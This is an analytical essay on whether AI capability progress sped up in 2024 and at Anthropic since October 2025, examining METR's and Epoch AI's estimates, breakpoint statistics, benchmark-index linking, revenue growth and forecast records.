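A real acceleration keeps the same start date as new data arrive, and it usually shows up in outcomes that other people record for other reasons. A false one tends to start later each time the chart is extended, or to disappear when an analyst holds the models, tasks or sources constant. By these tests, AI progress in coding and mathematics very probably sped up in 2024. A second speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025 is likely, but its size is uncertain. The main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, and other analyses of the same index range from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

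### Anthropic's index since October 2025

The 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

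The interval allows for chance variation under one method. Changing the method gives the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and the lower end means hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speedup, so that without this help progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and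 warns that overfitting to benchmarks or unusually slow earlier growth could have inflated the 1.9-fold figure.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change of pace.

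A one-off jump can easily look like a steeper trend. Suppose an index rises by a steady 15 points a year, and one model adds an extra 9 points halfway through the last year. A line fitted to that year alone rises by 28.5 points, 1.9 times the old rate, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and got slopes of 1.63 and 1.69 times the earlier one. On this reading, the acceleration was real but smaller than it looks when the jump is ignored. The next year of data should help tell the two apart, because a one-off jump would not raise that year's slope.

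The answer matters for assessing risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models were low.

### The break that Epoch AI found

An earlier claim has a much more open method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI kept only the 17 that set a new record on its index, then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

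score = α + β × date + γ × max(0, date − τ)

Here τ is the date of the break, β is the slope before it and γ is the change in slope. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of τ and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a ratio of 1.85 with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1.

The estimated date of the break fits the usual explanation poorly. Epoch AI links the break to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but the first of these came out in September 2024, after the end of the break's 90% interval (March 2023 to 19 August 2024). A sudden jump in September could explain the mismatch. The fitted trend is two lines that have to meet, so it can't jump and would instead reach the higher level by turning upwards too early.

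Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which allows for a one-off jump, compared eight curves on four measures of capability. On three of them, including METR's time horizons, the best description was separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, with a jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's newest version, with scores up to August 2026, gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

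### The price of searching for a date

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst chose the break date before looking at the data. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the best one will often find a convincing break in a series that has none. For each date τ, the improvement in fit is

F(τ) = (RSS without a break − RSS with a break at τ) / (RSS with a break at τ / (n − 3))

where RSS is the sum of squared errors and n is the number of points. The *supremum test* takes the largest F over all the dates and compares it with the largest F that chance would produce in the same search.

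With 17 points, an F of 4.6 is significant at the 5% level if the date was fixed in advance. If the points are evenly spaced and the analyst searches the middle 80% of the series, about one steady trend in five will have an F above 4.6 somewhere. The threshold for a true 5% test rises to about 9.5. (Trying 5,000 dates isn't like running 5,000 separate tests, because neighbouring dates give almost the same fit.)

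The fit statistics that Epoch AI published imply an F-statistic of about 10. The ordinary p-value would be 0.7%, but allowing for the search for the breakpoint raises it to about 4%. The break is still significant at the 5% level, but by a much smaller margin.

That calculation assumes independent errors, which a series of records doesn't have. A lucky record, for example, stays on the chart until a much better model beats it. Simulation can deal with this:

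1. Fit one straight line to the real data and measure how much models scatter around it.
2. Generate scores for all 149 models from that line, with the real release dates and the same scatter.
3. Pick out the record-setters, search for the best break and write down its F.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and count how often F is at least as large as in the real data.

Epoch AI ran a different test, resampling its own data 2,000 times. The broken line scored better than the straight one in 80–90% of the samples, depending on the criterion. This shows that the result isn't due to one or two models. But if the real data contain a bend that arose by chance, most resamples will contain it too, so the test can't show how often a steady trend would produce such a bend.

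Analysts can take the date from an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning model, instead of searching the data for it, as long as they choose the event before seeing where the curve bends. If anyone chose October 2025 because Anthropic's scores seemed to turn upwards then, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow.

### How an index of changing benchmarks can bend

No single benchmark can track models from 2022 to 2026, because the old ones saturate and the new ones are too hard for early models. An index has to link them through models that took both. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI estimates the chance of a correct answer as

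chance = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and a measures how sharply a question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

The gain in ability inferred from a rise in score depends on *a*. Suppose a new benchmark replaces a saturated one, and over the next year the best score on it goes from 27% to 73%. In the formula, *a* × ability rises by 2. If *a* is 0.2, ability has risen by 10 points, but if *a* is 0.1, it has risen by 20. An analyst who has only a few models in common between the two benchmarks could easily misestimate *a* by a factor of two. If the estimate is half the true value, all progress on the new benchmark will look twice as fast as it was, and the line will bend at the changeover.

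The choice of new benchmarks can also distort the trend. If designers increasingly add coding and mathematics tests, and developers increasingly train for them, the index will speed up even if other abilities don't. But dprkay wonders whether such indices tend towards straight lines, since benchmark designers respond to models and developers respond to benchmarks. If so, an index could hide a real acceleration.

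Epoch AI checked that adding older data hardly changed the order of the models. But a bend depends on the distances between scores, which can change even if the order doesn't. Comparing the December 2025 and August 2026 versions of the index is a better check. GPT-4's score moved from 125.8 to 126.2 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 154.0 to 153.1. These changes are small compared with the rise of more than 25 points between the two models, so eight months of new results barely changed the bend.

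The comparison is limited because both versions fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so new results can't change the distance between them.

### Moving the end of the chart

If an apparent acceleration moves forward a year every time the chart is drawn a year later, the chart's cutoff date is causing it. Redrawing the chart as it would have looked a year ago takes almost no work if someone kept a dated snapshot. In the first section's example, where attackers never speed up, a chart drawn at the end of 2026 shows an average delay of 5.5 months for the January 2025 cohort and 1 month for the July 2026 cohort. A chart drawn a year earlier would have shown the same two figures for the January 2024 and July 2025 cohorts. The January 2024 cohort's average has since risen to 13.7 months.

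Without past snapshots of the data, an analyst can cut today's data at several *false end dates* and repeat the analysis for each. For incidents or exploited vulnerabilities, this also means deleting records added to the database after each false end date. Model scores need less care because a model's release date rarely changes.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough version of this check for Anthropic. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the company's best score rose by 12.9 points a year. The table shows how the rate after Sonnet 4.5 depends on where the data stop.

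| Last model included | Release date | Points a year since Sonnet 4.5 | Compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19.8 | × 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 22.8 | × 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 16.5 | × 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 16.4 | × 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 22.4 | × 1.7 |

Progress looks faster at every cut, which is evidence of a real change. But a single release raised the estimate from 1.3 to 1.7 in twelve days. Each score is also uncertain by two or three points, and the total rise from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.8 was under 11 points.

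New data provide the same kind of test for the 2024 break. Epoch AI's first analysis ended in December 2025. From GPT-5.2 Pro that month to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose by 7.4 points. It would have risen by 4.1 points at the slope from before the break and by 7.6 at the slope after it. No model had beaten Fable 5 by the start of August, so the rate looks lower if measured up to then, but that period includes part of the wait for the next record without the gain that record will bring.

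The April study used false end dates systematically. For its main index, Epoch AI fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how well it predicted later scores, then added one model at a time and repeated the test. Epoch AI chose the curve that best predicted scores over the next six months. A closer fit to old scores doesn't improve a curve's result on this test unless the curve also predicts later scores better.

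### Holding models, tasks and companies fixed

Keeping the contents of a series the same takes more work, because it may require retesting old models or getting figures broken down by source. The earlier sections did this with METR's revised tasks and with fixed panels of reporting companies. Epoch AI did a similar check for release timing. Because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, it also filled in a value for every day between records, and its conclusions stayed the same.

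WeirdML is an exception to the general acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that developers haven't focused their recent training on this kind of setting. The exception is therefore consistent with a speed-up only in the skills that companies train for. However, the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a break in the trend.

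The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that splitting the data by company shows that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. If each company sped up once, Anthropic's break could be the gain from large-scale reasoning training arriving a year late. AI agents speeding up research would then be a much less likely cause.

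This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer. It would also make a further doubling less likely, because a company can adopt a new training method only once.

Epoch AI's scores give some reason to doubt that OpenAI sped up only once. The company's best score rose by 12.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then by 21 points a year to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. If OpenAI also got faster in late 2025, a delayed gain at Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower in July, and extending the second period to its release lowers that rate to about 15 points a year, so the public scores don't settle whether OpenAI sped up again.

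### Simulating the recording process

A check that takes more work is to simulate how cases get into the data when nothing is speeding up, then chart the result. For an incident database, an analyst could generate 100 incidents every quarter, give each a reporting delay and a chance of news coverage, remove those nobody would have recorded yet, and chart the rest using the same method as for the real data. If the simulated charts often rise as steeply as the real one, the real rise is weak evidence of more incidents.

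For a capability index, the simulation would start with models whose true ability grows steadily. New benchmarks would arrive as the old ones saturate, and developers would stop reporting some of them. The analyst would then estimate the whole index from scratch in each simulation run. This would reveal bends in the trend caused by linking benchmarks, which a simulation that starts from finished index scores would miss.

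A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, so it helps to vary them. If a false acceleration of 1.9 appears only when simulated news coverage quadruples in a year, an analyst can check whether actual coverage grew that fast. It also helps to simulate a real acceleration, because a correction that removes every trend would pass a test in which the underlying rate never changes.

### Outcomes that someone else recorded

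The best evidence on whether an acceleration is real comes from a measure that doesn't share the chart's benchmarks, tasks or reporting rules, but such a measure is usually the most expensive to get. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both show a break in 2024, but both rely largely on software and mathematics tasks, so the same error could affect both.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses measurements OpenAI has published of the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a fitted break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

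Changing benchmarks can't have caused this bend, because the test set stayed the same. Reasoning training probably can't explain it either, since the figures are for base models, which haven't yet had that training. This is some evidence that something new happened in 2026, at least at OpenAI. But there are only 13 models, the break is close to the end of the series, and its date was found by searching. The bend may also reflect newer training data that resembles OpenAI's code more closely. And nobody knows how a given fall in log-perplexity translates into useful ability, so the figure of seven shouldn't be compared with METR's 1.9.

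Revenue is less tied to benchmarks, because customers decide what to pay for. Todd (2026), *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold.

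Two companies' combined revenue growth can accelerate even if neither company's growth rate changes. Suppose one company starts with $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with $1 billion and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The total really has accelerated, but it would be a mistake to look for a sudden improvement in either company's models to explain it.

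### Does work inside the labs tell a different story?

Naam's comparison with the companies' own task data supports the opposite conclusion. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also compares the companies' figures with an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model anywhere on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes.

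The matched comparison is fairer because the gap of 133 mixes the difference between benchmarks and real work with the difference between the best model and the ones in use at OpenAI. Naam lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, which could explain part of the larger gap but can't explain the gap of 33, since that one concerns OpenAI's own models.

The measures still aren't very comparable. One converts Epoch AI's index into METR's time horizons and extrapolates beyond most of the tasks METR has timed. The other covers jobs that staff chose to hand to an agent. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and METR's November results support him. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the tasks METR included to test judgement.

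Another objection on his list concerns impossible tasks, which could matter a great deal at 80% success. Suppose 15% of the tasks at every length fail because of missing files or confused requests. A model then has to succeed on 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. With the logistic curve from the section on the choice of models, that makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter, even though the model's ability is the same. This is not enough to explain a 33-fold gap, but broken tasks could account for a substantial part of it.

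OpenAI's data also look different at a lower success rate. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. On the same logistic curve, this is about 1.7 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every four months, which is close to METR's recent rate. The conversion is rough, and staff may have changed what they asked agents to do, but the result doesn't suggest that progress on real work is slow.

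A simpler problem with using Naam's comparison to test for acceleration is that his growth figures run from June to October 2026, after both Epoch AI's break and the one at Anthropic. Showing whether the pace changed would require internal data that begin well before one of those breaks and use similar tasks throughout.

### What the record of forecasts adds

People who dismissed steep AI trends have mostly been wrong recently. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts found that superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion in July.

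People who study these trends full-time have been surprised by them. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra didn't take that figure literally, because the interval around it was so wide, but by 5 March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Mowshowitz says METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

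Scoring forecasts before their deadlines creates a selection effect. If a forecast says something will take until December and it happens in July, the forecast is already wrong in July. A forecast that it will happen by December can't be proved wrong until the year ends. An analyst scoring in October will therefore have found a larger share of the forecasts that were too slow than of those that were too fast. The misses also aren't independent, because a year of unexpectedly fast AI progress makes many forecasts wrong at once.

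This can't explain misses as large as Todd's own on FrontierMath, where models reached almost three times the score he had expected. The record is a good reason not to assume that a steep line will soon flatten, or to treat a possible bias as if it were a measured one. It is weaker evidence that progress is accelerating, because someone who expects a quantity to double each year will underestimate it every year if it steadily triples.
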